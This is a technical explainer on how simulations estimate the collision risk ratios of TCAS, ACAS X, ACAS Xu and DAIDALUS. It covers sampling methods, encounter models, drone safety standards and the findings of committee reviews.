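Each encounter runs twice, so it can end in one of four ways. The table below shows the outcomes of a million encounters in which the ownship follows TCAS 7.1 advisories and the intruder also carries TCAS but its crew ignores it. The counts follow from the ratios that Espindle and colleagues report.

| | NMAC with TCAS | No NMAC with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| NMAC without TCAS | 166 (unresolved) | 2,934 (prevented) |
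| No NMAC without TCAS | 132 (induced) | 996,768 |

Without TCAS there would be 3,100 NMACs. With it there are 298, so the risk ratio is 298 / 3,100, or 9.61%. This is the sum of an unresolved ratio of 166 / 3,100 (5.34%) and an induced ratio of 132 / 3,100 (4.27%). The chance that TCAS turns a safe encounter into an NMAC is much lower than the induced ratio, at 132 in 996,900 or about 1 in 7,600, because it is a share of the safe encounters rather than of the NMACs expected without TCAS.

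Unresolved and induced NMACs are counted separately because a good overall ratio can hide how often a system induces them. In the table, where one crew does not respond, nearly half of the remaining NMACs would not have happened without TCAS. If both crews respond, the same million encounters leave about 40 unresolved NMACs and 10 induced ones. One crew's failure to respond multiplies the unresolved risk by about 4 and the induced risk by about 14. TCAS sends the two aircraft in opposite vertical directions, and if only one complies, that aircraft may move into the other's path.

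### Inside the simulator

The simulator starts with two flight paths from the encounter model and moves both aircraft forward in small time steps, each a tenth of a second in the TCAS study. At each step, sensor models add errors to the intruder's true position. The airborne radar in the simulations by Serres and colleagues, for example, has a random error of 70 feet in range and 1 degree in direction, plus a constant bias for each encounter. At a distance of 4 nautical miles, a 1-degree error shifts the intruder's measured position sideways by more than 400 feet.

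Tracking software combines these measurements into an estimate of the intruder's position and motion, which the avoidance logic uses to decide whether to alert. If it does, a pilot model selects a maneuver after a delay and passes it to a model of the aircraft's motion, which limits how fast the aircraft can climb or turn. The next step starts from the aircraft's new position. After the encounter, the program checks how close the two aircraft came to each other and whether this counts as an NMAC.

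For the avoidance logic, the TCAS study used the source code of a commercial unit, supplied by its manufacturer, Honeywell. Espindle and colleagues checked it in their simulator against several hundred test scenarios from RTCA. Their simulated pilots either responded exactly as TCAS assumes or ignored the advisory. They also ran each pairing of TCAS units with the lower transponder address on one aircraft and then on the other, because the address affects how the two units coordinate.

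A drone adds more delay. For most types of equipment, Serres and colleagues allow 4 seconds before the remote pilot's display shows the traffic and the guidance, 5 seconds for the pilot to respond to a first resolution advisory, and 1 second for the command to reach the aircraft. In those 10 seconds, two aircraft closing at 400 knots get 1.1 nautical miles closer. They used DAIDALUS, a rule-based algorithm from NASA, as the avoidance logic, and added TCAS II in some runs. They left ACAS Xu for future work.

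The parts of the loop affect one another, so an engineer cannot judge a sensor or a delay in isolation. A better radar may make no difference if the pilot reacts too late to use the extra warning. Edwards and Mackay give this as the reason engineers typically use such simulations to find out how good the sensors have to be (*Determining Required Surveillance Performance for Unmanned Aircraft Sense and Avoid*). The loop normally models all equipment as working. In the assessment of drone equipment, MITRE analyzed failures separately, using the simulation results as inputs.

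### What the TCAS study found

Version 7.1 contained two changes. One improved how TCAS reverses an advisory that is not working. The other replaced the spoken instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because more pilots than expected had responded to the old wording in the wrong direction. Espindle and colleagues ran 500,000 encounters from the 2008 American correlated model for each combination of equipment and pilot response. The ownship's crew always responded.

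| Intruder | Risk ratio, version 7.0 | Risk ratio, version 7.1 | NMACs per flight hour, version 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has TCAS, crew responds | 1.61% | 1.59% | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Has TCAS, crew does not respond | 9.85% | 9.61% | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| No TCAS | 12.46% | 12.29% | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last column takes two more numbers. In the radar data, there were 0.0163 encounters per flight hour, and without TCAS a simulated encounter between two aircraft of the kind in the first row ends in an NMAC with a probability of 0.0031. So

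NMACs per flight hour = 0.0163 × 0.0031 × 0.0159 = 8.0 × 10⁻⁷

or one in about 1.2 million flight hours. Without TCAS, the rate would be 0.0163 × 0.0031 = 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, or one in about 20,000 hours. Against an intruder without TCAS, the baseline probability is 0.0032, and one NMAC remains in about 156,000 hours.

Each row assumes that all encounters are of one kind, so a realistic figure has to be a weighted average of the rows. If four in five intruder crews responded, for example, the ratio for TCAS-equipped intruders would be 0.8 × 1.59% + 0.2 × 9.61%, or 3.2%.

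The hourly rates are less certain than the ratios. The radar data imply a baseline probability of 0.0026, while the simulation gives 0.0030 before altimeter errors are added. The program arranges each encounter so that the aircraft have the intended miss distance 40 seconds after the start, but a maneuver shortly before or after that moment can bring them closer. The extra NMACs raise the hourly rate by about 15% but have little effect on the ratio, because they are in both its numerator and its denominator.

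An average encounter rate for the whole country also fits few actual flights. Class A airspace, which begins at 18,000 feet, accounted for about half of the recorded flight hours but only 1% of the encounters. An hour there therefore had about one fiftieth of the average number of encounters. A large drone that cruises above 18,000 feet would have far fewer encounters than average, except while climbing and descending.

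TCAS does better against a crew that ignores its TCAS advisories than against an aircraft without TCAS, even though neither intruder reacts. The likely reason is that, in the simulation, aircraft with TCAS report altitude in steps of 25 feet, while those without it report in steps of 100 feet, which makes their climbs and descents harder to track. In earlier simulations with the European encounter model, both kinds of intruder used 25-foot steps, and TCAS version 7.0 had a risk ratio of 23.1% against each.

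The study could not measure the main benefit of the new wording because its simulated pilots either obeyed or did nothing, and none flew the wrong way. The small improvement in the first row comes mostly from telling pilots to level off where version 7.0 would have let them keep climbing or descending at a slower rate.

An aircraft that levels off might also meet a third aircraft, which the encounter model cannot represent because it contains only two. Espindle and colleagues therefore recreated encounters recorded near Boston in which TCAS had issued an advisory to adjust vertical speed. Of 518 such encounters, 493 had enough data to simulate. The simulated TCAS issued an advisory in only 239 of them, and in 130 of those the advisory matched the recorded one on all three features compared. The new wording would have changed 28 encounters, 19 of them with a third aircraft nearby, and caused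 no advisories against a third aircraft.

That is reassuring about the wording, though 19 cases are few. The low match rate is more troubling. The team used smoothed radar tracks and expected small random variations in them to reproduce more of the advisories, which suggests that many of these encounters were close to the alert threshold. Such errors probably affect estimates of how often a system alerts more than they affect the risk ratio, which depends on encounters well past the threshold.

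### Why 500,000 ordinary encounters are too few

If a program draws N encounters exactly as often as the encounter model produces them, the natural estimate of an NMAC probability p is the share of encounters that end in one. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

When both crews respond, the probability of an NMAC per encounter, p, is 0.0031 × 0.0159, or 4.9 × 10⁻⁵, which gives about 25 NMACs in 500,000 encounters. The standard error of p is 9.9 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of p. The risk ratio would therefore be 1.59% with a standard error of 0.32 percentage points, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.0% to 2.2%. Reducing the standard error to 1% of the risk ratio would take 10,000 NMACs, or about 200 million encounters.

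The problem gets worse as the system improves, because a better system leaves fewer NMACs to count. Against an intruder whose crew does not respond, the same 500,000 encounters would produce about 150 NMACs.

### Drawing dangerous encounters on purpose

Importance sampling is a way around this. The program draws dangerous encounters much more often than they occur and gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. The estimate becomes

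P̂ = (1/N) Σ wᵢ Iᵢ, with wᵢ = p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here Iᵢ is 1 if encounter i ends in an NMAC and 0 if it does not. The probability of drawing encounter xᵢ is p(xᵢ) in the encounter model and q(xᵢ) in the altered version. On average the two changes cancel out:

Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × I(x) = Σ p(x) × I(x) = P(NMAC)

The only condition is that q must be nonzero for any encounter that could end in an NMAC. The risk ratio is the total weight of NMACs with the system divided by the total weight without it.

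Espindle and colleagues altered only the horizontal miss distance h and the vertical miss distance v. The rest of the encounter model is the same in p and q and cancels, which leaves

w = p(v | altitude layer, vertical rates) × p(h | v, altitude layer, airspeeds) / [g(v) × f(h)]

where g and f are the new distributions for the two distances. The program drew a horizontal miss of less than 500 feet 95% of the time and a vertical miss of less than 100 feet 47.5% of the time. Both happen together in 45% of draws, so about 226,000 of the 500,000 encounters were on course for an NMAC, compared with about 1,500 in an ordinary sample. Each of the 226,000 has an average weight of roughly 0.003 / 0.45, or 1/150.

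If TCAS fails to resolve 1.28% of them, there are about 2,900 unresolved NMACs to study. An ordinary sample would need 73 million encounters to produce as many. The gain in precision is somewhat smaller than this suggests, because the weights vary. The standard error now depends on the squares of the weights:

SE² = (1/N) × [(1/N) Σ wᵢ² Iᵢ − P̂²]

The squares also show the main danger of the method. In the TCAS study, only 1 draw in 1,000 had a vertical miss of 900 feet or more, and 1 in 20 had a horizontal miss of more than 500 feet, so 25 of the 500,000 encounters would have had both. If a tenth of the encounter model's traffic were in that region, each of the 25 would have a weight of 2,000. A single induced NMAC among them would add 0.004 to the estimated probability, more than the entire risk without TCAS. If there were no induced NMACs among them, the estimate would omit the risk of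 induced NMACs in that region.

Espindle and colleagues had some protection against this. They first ran a million ordinary encounters against version 7.0, found that the vast majority of those that ended in an NMAC had small planned miss distances, and chose f and g to match. As a further check, they estimated the baseline probability with both importance sampling and a million ordinary encounters, and got 0.0030 each time.

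Serres and colleagues simulated at least a million encounters for each scenario and estimated the uncertainty in the risk ratio by bootstrapping. They drew a new set of encounters at random from those already simulated, allowing repeats, and recalculated the risk ratio. They did this 100 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval, so each end of the interval depends on only two or three repetitions. The interval reflects only random sampling error, not errors in the encounter model, which would shift every repetition in the same direction.

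### The cross-entropy method

The best possible q would draw only encounters that end in an NMAC, each in proportion to its probability in the encounter model. Nobody can specify this distribution in advance, because that would require knowing which encounters end in an NMAC. The preliminary run in the TCAS study was one round of approximating this distribution by hand. Katz and colleagues mention the cross-entropy method as a systematic way to adapt q over several rounds.

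The program starts with a guess at the sampling distribution, simulates a batch of encounters and keeps those that end in an NMAC. It then fits a new sampling distribution to those encounters, using their weights, and repeats. Cross-entropy measures how badly one probability distribution matches another, and each fit makes it as small as the chosen type of distribution allows.

When the distribution is made of steps, like the one in the TCAS study, the program fits it by setting each step's probability to that step's share of the NMACs' total weight. Suppose the NMACs in one round have a total weight of 6 for planned vertical misses below 100 feet, 3 for those between 100 and 200 feet, and 1 for larger ones. The next round then draws from these ranges 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. If a batch contains too few NMACs, the program can keep the closest approaches instead and tighten the limit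 on how close they must be from round to round.

A range that happens to produce no NMACs in an early round would get a probability of zero, and the program would never sample from it again. Users therefore usually keep a minimum probability for every range. This minimum matters most for induced NMACs, which can begin from planned miss distances that look safe.

### Testing two versions on the same encounters

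When both crews respond, the risk ratios of versions 7.0 and 7.1 differ by 0.02 percentage points. Testing each version on its own random sample could easily hide such a small difference, because one sample might contain harder encounters than the other. When both versions face the same encounters, only those that end in an NMAC under one version but not the other affect the comparison.

Espindle and colleagues report how often this happens. When both crews respond, NMACs that occur with 7.0 but not with 7.1 have a rate of 11.8 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and the reverse has a rate of 0.67 × 10⁻⁹. Dividing by 0.0163 gives probabilities per encounter of b = 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ and c = 4.1 × 10⁻⁸. With p₁ and p₂ for the NMAC probabilities of the two versions, each about 5 × 10⁻⁵, the standard error of the difference is approximately

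√((p₁ + p₂) / N) with separate samples

√((b + c) / N) with the same encounters

For the difference between versions to be twice its standard error, each version would need about 850 million ordinary encounters if they were tested on separate samples, but 6.6 million if they were tested on the same sample. Importance sampling reduces both numbers.

The comparison clearly favors the upgrade. For each NMAC that version 7.1 adds, it prevents about 18 when both crews respond, 30 when the intruder's crew does not, and 66 when the intruder has no TCAS. (The study's text gives the last two figures as 3.7 and 8, but its table of rates contradicts them.) The size of the benefit is less certain. When the intruder's crew does not respond, the rates in that table imply a net reduction of 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ NMACs per flight hour, while the risk ratios imply only 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

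A shared sample can also show that a change has no effect. The team tested a minor correction to the TCAS display logic by running the same 500,000 encounters with and without it for seven combinations of equipment and response, and no outcome differed. With separate samples, the two totals would have differed by chance even if the correction did nothing.

Developers of small drones use the same design. In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for an Amazon delivery drone to choose its escape direction. One steers directly away from the point where the intruder should pass. The other steers away from the whole plane in which the intruder is likely to be, because cameras measure direction well but distance badly. The team tested both methods, along with a drone that took no evasive action, on one fixed set of simulated encounters. The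 method that allowed for camera error had a substantially lower risk ratio.

### The same system with a different encounter model

The risk ratio of TCAS 7.0 depends heavily on the encounter model that generates the traffic. The table below compares the 2008 American model with two older ones, MITRE's American model and the European model. Espindle and colleagues took the figures for the two older models from a 2005 RTCA study.

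| Intruder | American model (2008) | MITRE model | European model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has TCAS, crew responds | 1.61% | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Has TCAS, crew does not respond | 9.85% | 9.0% | 23.1% |
| No TCAS | 12.46% | 9.3% | 23.1% |

The software is the same in every column, but the ratio for a crew that does not respond is more than twice as high under the European model as under the 2008 American one. No model is the easiest test in every row, since MITRE's gives the highest ratio in the top row and the lowest in the other two.

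Figures from Espindle and colleagues suggest that the larger share of climbing and descending intruders in the European model explains only a small part of the gap. In the 2008 American model, 70% of intruders without TCAS fly level. The ratio is 10.81% against those that do and 16.10% against those that don't. If only 35 to 55% flew level, as in the European model, the overall ratio would rise to between 13% and 14%. Even if none flew level, it would be 16.1%, still well below 23.1%. The rest must come from other differences, such as how sharply the aircraft maneuver, what the ownship is doing, and how the paths cross.

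The choice of model can even reverse the conclusion about whether a change helps. The RTCA study tested the change to reversals without the new wording. Against an intruder without TCAS, the change lowered the risk ratio from 23.1% to 22.1% with the European model and raised it from 9.3% to 9.8% with MITRE's. The choice of model may not account for the whole difference, because the MITRE runs used 100-foot altitude steps for these intruders and the European runs used 25-foot steps.

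A lower risk ratio can also accompany a higher rate of NMACs, because the ratio does not account for how often encounters occur. Encounters are about seven times as frequent in the American data as in the European data. Against a crew that does not respond, version 7.0 would therefore leave 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ NMACs per flight hour in the United States and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ in Europe, even though its American risk ratio is less than half the European one.

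A risk ratio therefore depends on both the system and the encounter model. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carries it. This corresponds to the risk ratio of 12.46% in the table. With the European model, the factor would be about 4.

### From near mid-air collision to collision

To turn an NMAC rate into a collision rate, analysts multiply it by the probability that an NMAC is also a collision. This probability depends mainly on the size of the aircraft. Seen along the direction of relative motion, the NMAC zone is 1,000 feet wide and 200 feet high, and the aircraft fill only a small part of it.

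Underhill, Maki and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model*, use a probability that an NMAC becomes a collision of 0.025 for two crewed aircraft and between 0.0006 and 0.001 for a small drone and a crewed aircraft. When both crews obey TCAS 7.1, 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ NMACs per flight hour remain. Multiplying that rate by 0.025 gives 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per flight hour, or one in 50 million flight hours. The upper limit of 0.1 that Katz and colleagues cite would give one in about 12 million.

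Multiplying in this way assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the avoidance system does not change how NMACs are distributed within the zone. A system that acts too late might still turn many direct hits into misses of 80 feet, but the risk ratio would not reflect this. A system that induces NMACs could also bring aircraft closer together than chance would.

Underhill and colleagues used the two probabilities to test whether a small drone that meets the industry standard is as safe as a pilot looking out of the window. They simulated pairs of crewed aircraft whose pilots could see and avoid each other. The risk ratio was between 0.004 and 0.24, depending on visibility and how well the pilots searched. Multiplying it by 0.025, the probability for crewed aircraft, gives 0.0001 to 0.006. The standard allows a small drone a risk ratio of 0.30, and multiplying that by the probability for drones gives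 0.00018 to 0.0003.

The drone is therefore safer than most of the range for crewed aircraft, but not safer than the best case in that range. Underhill and colleagues still conclude that the standard is strict enough, because their simulation makes human pilots look better than they are. The simulated pilots know the other aircraft's exact position and speed as soon as they see it, and use DAIDALUS to choose maneuvers.

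The argument depends on small drones being hard to hit, so it does not apply to the large aircraft ACAS Xu was designed for. The Global Hawk has a wingspan similar to an airliner's. If the probability of a collision given an NMAC is the same as for crewed aircraft, the drone's risk ratio has to match the pilots' directly, and 0.30 is worse than every value in the range from 0.004 to 0.24.

### The ratios that standards require

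The 0.30 comes from F3442, a standard for small drones from ASTM International, an American standards body. According to *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2024) by ASSURE, a university research alliance that the FAA funds, the standard's 2023 edition sets two limits for intruders that do not broadcast their position. The risk ratio for NMACs may be at most 0.3, and the corresponding ratio for losses of well clear, which are breaches of the larger separation volume around the drone, may be at most 0.5.

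The second ratio has the same form as the first:

P(loss of well clear | encounter, with the system) / P(loss of well clear | encounter, without it)

Its value depends on the size of the volume. For large drones and intruders with transponders, Serres and colleagues count a loss of well clear when the altitude difference is below 450 feet, the predicted horizontal miss distance is below 4,000 feet, and a modified time to closest approach is below 35 seconds. With r for the horizontal distance, c for the closing speed and D for 4,000 feet, that time is

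τ = (r² − D²) / (r × c)

or zero if the aircraft are already within D. Two aircraft 3 nautical miles apart and closing at 300 knots have a τ of 34 seconds. They have therefore lost well clear if they are at similar altitudes and on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. For intruders without transponders, the horizontal limit is 2,200 feet and there is no time margin.

ASSURE compared the two limits with the performance of real pilots. Researchers recorded when 137 pilots from a university flight school noticed another aircraft, used the results to adjust a model of human sight, and ran that model in simulated encounters. Their ratios were in line with 0.5 and 0.3 across most of the range of pilot attentiveness. The researchers concluded that the standard is at least as safe as two crewed aircraft avoiding each other by sight. The FAA has not yet reviewed the report. The tests covered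 student pilots in cruise flight over rural Mississippi, so other pilots in busier airspace might do better or worse.

These limits apply to a different class of aircraft from ACAS Xu's. ASTM's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025), the current edition of F3442, covers drones up to 25 feet across that fly below 100 knots, mostly at low altitude. The limits may also change, because the first task in ASTM's *Revision of F3442-25 Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* is to refine the risk ratios using research that includes the studies by ASSURE and Underhill's team. ASTM also plans a separate standard for drones that avoid traffic by receiving its broadcasts, and *New Specification for Cooperative Detect and Avoid System Requirements* allows for risk criteria that differ from F3442's.

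By contrast, RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022), the general standard for larger drones known as DO-365, gives no risk ratio in its scope statement. The statement records that, during work on the original version, some committee members objected that they had no top-level performance requirement from which to derive the detailed ones and no formal safety analysis to guide them. The FAA responded by setting up a panel to determine which equipment is sufficient for which operations, so the judgment about how much risk is acceptable moved from the standard to the FAA's own analysis.

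*Towards a Quantitative Approach for Determining DAA System Risk Ratio* points out that Transport Canada's guidance sets a target ratio of 0.5 but does not define the collision volume. Developers could therefore choose different volumes and report ratios that can't be compared. The paper recommends using the NMAC, which an international group of aviation authorities already uses in its own definition.

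A manufacturer also can't establish one risk ratio for a sensor and reuse it everywhere. After flight tests of three sensors, NRC Canada's *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024) concluded that each combination of sensor, drone and airspace needs its own assessment. Flying enough encounters for every combination would be impractical, so in a test guide from ASTM (2026), flight tests check the models of the sensors and other components, and simulations with those models then produce the risk ratios.

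## What the large simulations found about ACAS X and ACAS Xu

The most detailed public results are for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners. In 2013, after fifteen months of tuning, Holland and colleagues reported that its simulated risk of a near mid-air collision (NMAC) was 59% lower than TCAS's. It also issued 59% fewer alerts, and 28% fewer of the climb and descend advisories that disrupt air traffic most. (One passage of their paper gives 50% for alerts, but the abstract and summary table give 59%.) Less is public about the results for ACAS Xu, and most of it comes from the minutes of a single committee meeting.

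### Nine rounds of tuning

Each round started with a complete logic table, from which ACAS X picks its advisories. The team ran the new table and TCAS through the same encounters and compared the results. To measure safety, it counted NMACs in millions of encounters drawn from the 2008 American encounter model. To see how often each system would disturb normal traffic, it simulated more than 100,000 real encounters that an FAA monitoring program had recorded in 21 busy areas around airports. It also searched these real encounters for behavior that might make pilots distrust the system, such as reversing an advisory.

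ACAS X had to match or beat TCAS on every measure. Where it fell short, the team ranked the problems, worked out which penalties had caused them, and changed those penalties or added new ones. A computer then recalculated the table, and the team reran the simulations. Katz and colleagues note that rerunning the simulations after every change takes a lot of computation. Engineers can reduce it by using a surrogate model, a fast approximation that predicts how a change in the penalties will affect the results.

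The first ACAS X table reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one encounter, its advice changed direction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a first reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. By the last round, ACAS X reversed its advice about two thirds less often than TCAS. It also issued 53% fewer advisories to cross the intruder's altitude, which pilots are reluctant to follow, after initially issuing 54% more than TCAS.

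The first three tables also produced more advisories to climb or descend than TCAS, although they alerted less often overall. The team added a penalty that grows with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical rate and the advised one, so that the system would favor gentler advisories. As a side effect, ACAS X has to strengthen its advice 6% more often than TCAS, because it starts with the mildest advisory that seems safe.

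Many of the alerts that ACAS X avoided were for encounters that posed little danger. About half of the recorded TCAS alerts occurred when an aircraft flying by sight passed a controlled aircraft with the normal vertical separation of 500 feet. If two aircraft in level flight approach head-on with that separation, TCAS always alerts, while the tuned ACAS X does not. Across all recorded encounters of this kind, ACAS X issued 67% fewer alerts than TCAS.

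The table below shows the final risk ratios, split into NMACs that the system caused and those that it failed to prevent.

| | Induced | Unresolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | 1.62% | 1.90% | 3.60% |
| ACAS X | 0.81% | 0.67% | 1.48% |

(The two parts for TCAS add up to 3.52%, a small discrepancy that the paper does not explain.) ACAS X halved the induced risk but cut the unresolved risk by about two thirds. As a result, induced NMACs make up more than half of the remaining risk with ACAS X, compared with 45% with TCAS.

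Both systems used the same transponder data, so the improvement comes from the logic, not better sensors. Alerts fell by 43% to 67% depending on the area, but by only 25% in the airspace around smaller airports with a control tower.

### ACAS Xu against DAIDALUS

The ACAS Xu results come from the review of the draft standard on 9 September 2020. According to the minutes from RTCA, engineers compared the final Xu software with DAIDALUS, NASA's rule-based detect-and-avoid algorithm, combined with TCAS II for collision avoidance. DAIDALUS was the reference algorithm for the general detect-and-avoid standard, so this combination represented equipment that already met the requirements. The simulated pilots responded to a first resolution advisory after five seconds and to later ones after three.

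The engineers sorted the outcomes by severity into minimal, minor, major and hazardous categories, which are not defined in the minutes. Xu did better than DAIDALUS in the major and hazardous categories but worse in the minimal and minor ones. Both systems stayed well below the acceptable limits. Xu also lost well clear more often than DAIDALUS when the drone received other aircraft's position broadcasts (ADS-B).

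This pattern arises because a DAIDALUS warning comes on average 15 seconds before an Xu resolution advisory. An earlier maneuver preserves more distance, but an earlier alert is also more likely to concern an aircraft that would have passed safely. The two committees had accepted more mild violations in exchange for alert timing that suited normal operations.

Davies and Wu (2018), in *Comparative Analysis of ACAS-Xu and DAIDALUS Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, found a similar difference in an earlier version of Xu. They fed recordings of seven test-flight encounters into DAIDALUS and compared its output with what Xu had displayed in flight. Both systems gave their first, milder alerts at about the same time, but DAIDALUS issued its warnings 10 to 15 seconds before Xu's collision avoidance alerts. In several encounters, Xu also temporarily marked every available heading as unsafe and recommended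 none, in one case for about 15 seconds. The changes presented in 2020 include a mechanism to reduce this problem.

The engineers used recorded American traffic to count nuisance alerts. When the drone received position broadcasts, Xu issued far fewer warning-level alerts than DAIDALUS, but its corrective alerts, which tell the pilot to change course to remain well clear, were late slightly more often. When the drone received only transponder replies, Xu issued slightly more corrective alerts. The presenter considered this acceptable because the NMAC probability calculated for DAIDALUS was three times as high. The minutes contain no other figure comparing the two systems' NMAC risk and do not include the number of encounters used in the comparison.

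Comparisons with TCAS were less clear. One engineer said that Xu generally issues resolution advisories a few seconds earlier than TCAS. An FAA official then cited high-altitude results in which Xu alerted later than TCAS, at 28 or 29 seconds before closest approach rather than about 31. Both could be true at different altitudes, but the minutes contain no explanation for the difference. One study also found that Xu issued corrective alerts about eight times as often as TCAS issued resolution advisories. The engineer who reported this warned that the two kinds of alert are not equivalent, but the result suggests that remote pilots will see many more alerts than airline pilots do.

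The engineers marked in red every measure on which Xu did worse than the baseline, and gave a reason why each worse result was not harmful. The reasons may all be good, but explaining exceptions after seeing the results leaves more room for judgment than applying limits set in advance, which is what the committee did for the severity categories.

### Faults repaired during the final review

Reviewers' comments on the draft led to several corrections to the software. One fixed how Xu looked up values in its horizontal coordination table, which determines whether it tells the other aircraft not to turn left or not to turn right. A wrong lookup could therefore constrain the other aircraft in the wrong direction. The minutes do not record how often this happened or whether it had caused any simulated NMACs.

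Another correction fixed the vertical logic, which had not properly carried over data about several intruders from one cycle to the next. The tracking software also needed repairs. It could fail to match different sensors' tracks of the same aircraft at close range, and it often lost radar tracks when both aircraft were maneuvering. Reviewers found a rounding problem with angles only when they ran versions of the software written in languages other than Julia.

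A good average result does not rule out faults like these. For example, horizontal coordination matters only when both aircraft can exchange the messages it uses, so an error in it may have little effect on a risk ratio calculated over all encounters. Code review and tests of individual functions are better suited to finding such an error.

After the corrections, engineers repeated the safety and performance analyses, so the September results apply to the corrected software. They had also adjusted some penalties and halved the number of times Xu changed the recommended heading during an advisory, without reducing safety in the simulations.

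Manufacturers who write their own version of the software can check it against a set of about 2,600 test encounters with expected outputs. Half of these test whether the software correctly matches tracks from different sensors. The set also includes artificial cases that make the program run rarely used branches of its code. Passing these tests shows that a product behaves like the reference software, but not that the reference software is safe.

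### Drones that turn slowly and encounters built to be hard

Large drones differ greatly in how well they maneuver. Lincoln Laboratory therefore calculated risk ratios for a range of turn rates, acceleration limits, sensors and pilot delays, using encounters from the American correlated model. Each chart summarized 300 million simulated encounters but covered many combinations, so each point rests on only part of that total.

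The risk ratio changed little with the drone's maneuverability. In some cases it was lower for a less maneuverable drone, because Xu becomes more sensitive and alerts more often when it accounts for the aircraft's slow turns. The simulated pilots ignored all guidance for remaining well clear and responded only to resolution advisories, so this tested only the last layer of protection.

The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory ran separate tests with encounters that engineers had designed to be difficult. It used ten classes of vertical maneuvers and added thirteen classes of horizontal ones, such as parallel and crossing tracks, to challenge Xu's turn advisories. Xu had fewer NMACs than TCAS, and fewer than DAIDALUS with TCAS, in most classes, even though the simulated DAIDALUS pilots responded to warnings that came well before Xu's resolution advisories.

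An earlier round produced more borderline results, and engineers adjusted the penalties to remove them. The final round is therefore weaker evidence than a first test on new encounters would have been.

The Johns Hopkins team also measured the benefit of coordinating turns by running the thirteen horizontal classes with and without coordination, ignoring all vertical advisories. Coordination reduced NMACs by 45.6% overall, but increased them in two classes, by an average of 15.9%. In one of these classes, the NMACs were concentrated at airspeeds below 100 feet per second (59 knots), which the presenter considered unrealistically slow, but the other class showed no such pattern. The presenter attributed the remaining cases to the choice of maneuver, not to the coordination message.

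Several tests used more than two aircraft. Two artificial sets contained 250,000 encounters each, and a third imitated the dense traffic of the Los Angeles basin. Xu had far fewer NMACs than TCAS, partly because it could turn when there was no safe way to climb or descend. It still failed to resolve some of the Los Angeles encounters.

Another 100,000 encounters simulated crossing paths between an intruder and a drone with little ability to climb. Xu had no more NMACs than TCAS, and in some configurations far fewer. A further test limited both climbs and turns to those of a typical high-altitude, long-endurance drone. Xu again outperformed TCAS throughout, but had more NMACs than DAIDALUS in some classes when the intruder had no avoidance system. In one example, the intruder's turn made its track noisy, and Xu turned the drone toward the intruder. The presenter attributed DAIDALUS's advantage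 to its earlier alerts, which matter more when an aircraft needs a long time to get out of the way.

### When one aircraft turns and the other climbs

An airliner's collision avoidance system, TCAS, only tells it to climb, descend or level off, while a drone might receive only instructions to turn. This could be dangerous if the drone also changes altitude. Near its maximum altitude, for example, a drone may be unable to turn without descending. If TCAS has just told an airliner to pass below the drone, both aircraft would then be descending.

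In *Interoperability of Horizontal and Vertical Resolution Advisories*, Londner (2015) simulated several million encounters to find out how much this matters. The drone used only the horizontal logic of ACAS Xu, and the airliner used TCAS or ACAS Xa. To create a worst case, Londner had the drone ignore its first instruction to turn and instead change its vertical rate toward the airliner's intended path. For comparison, the risk ratio against an ordinary intruder that received no advisories was 0.030 for TCAS and 0.014 for Xa.

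Changes in vertical rate of up to 500 feet per minute did not raise the risk above the TCAS baseline. Larger changes could, but the risk stayed below the baseline in every case when the two aircraft coordinated, with the airliner's system instructing the drone not to climb or not to descend. Turning as instructed also greatly reduced the risk. Even without coordination, only one combination then exceeded its baseline: TCAS against a drone that could climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute and changed its vertical rate by that much.

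Timing explains much of the danger. If the drone changes its vertical rate early, the airliner's system can account for it, and if the drone changes it late, the aircraft have usually passed each other. Across all encounters with the most agile drone, TCAS alerted an average of 7 seconds after Xu, compared with only 2.7 seconds in those that ended in an NMAC.

The simulations also exposed a fault in the development version of Xa. Many NMACs occurred when Xu alerted six seconds after Xa, just as the airliner's pilot began to respond. Londner traced these NMACs to unwanted behavior in how Xa reversed advisories.

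These risk ratios are not directly comparable with those from other studies. Londner found a ratio of 3.0% for TCAS 7.1 against an intruder without advisories, while Espindle and colleagues found 12.29% with the same encounter model. Finer altitude reporting may explain part of the difference, but the 2009 study still found 9.61% against intruders that reported in 25-foot steps and ignored their advisories, so other settings must also matter. The comparison between TCAS and Xa within one study is more reliable than either ratio alone.

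### How much each kind of advisory contributes

The minutes contain no overall risk ratio for ACAS Xu. The closest public substitute is in *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (Katz, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2022), which tested separate ACAS X logics for turns, vertical maneuvers and speed changes on encounters from the American correlated model. The risk ratios below are calculated from the paper's NMAC probabilities.

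| Advisories that the pilot follows | NMACs per encounter | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.01 × 10⁻³ | 100% |
| Speed only | 1.32 × 10⁻³ | 44% |
| Turns only | 8.08 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7% |
| Vertical only | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7% |
| Turns and vertical | 1.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6% |

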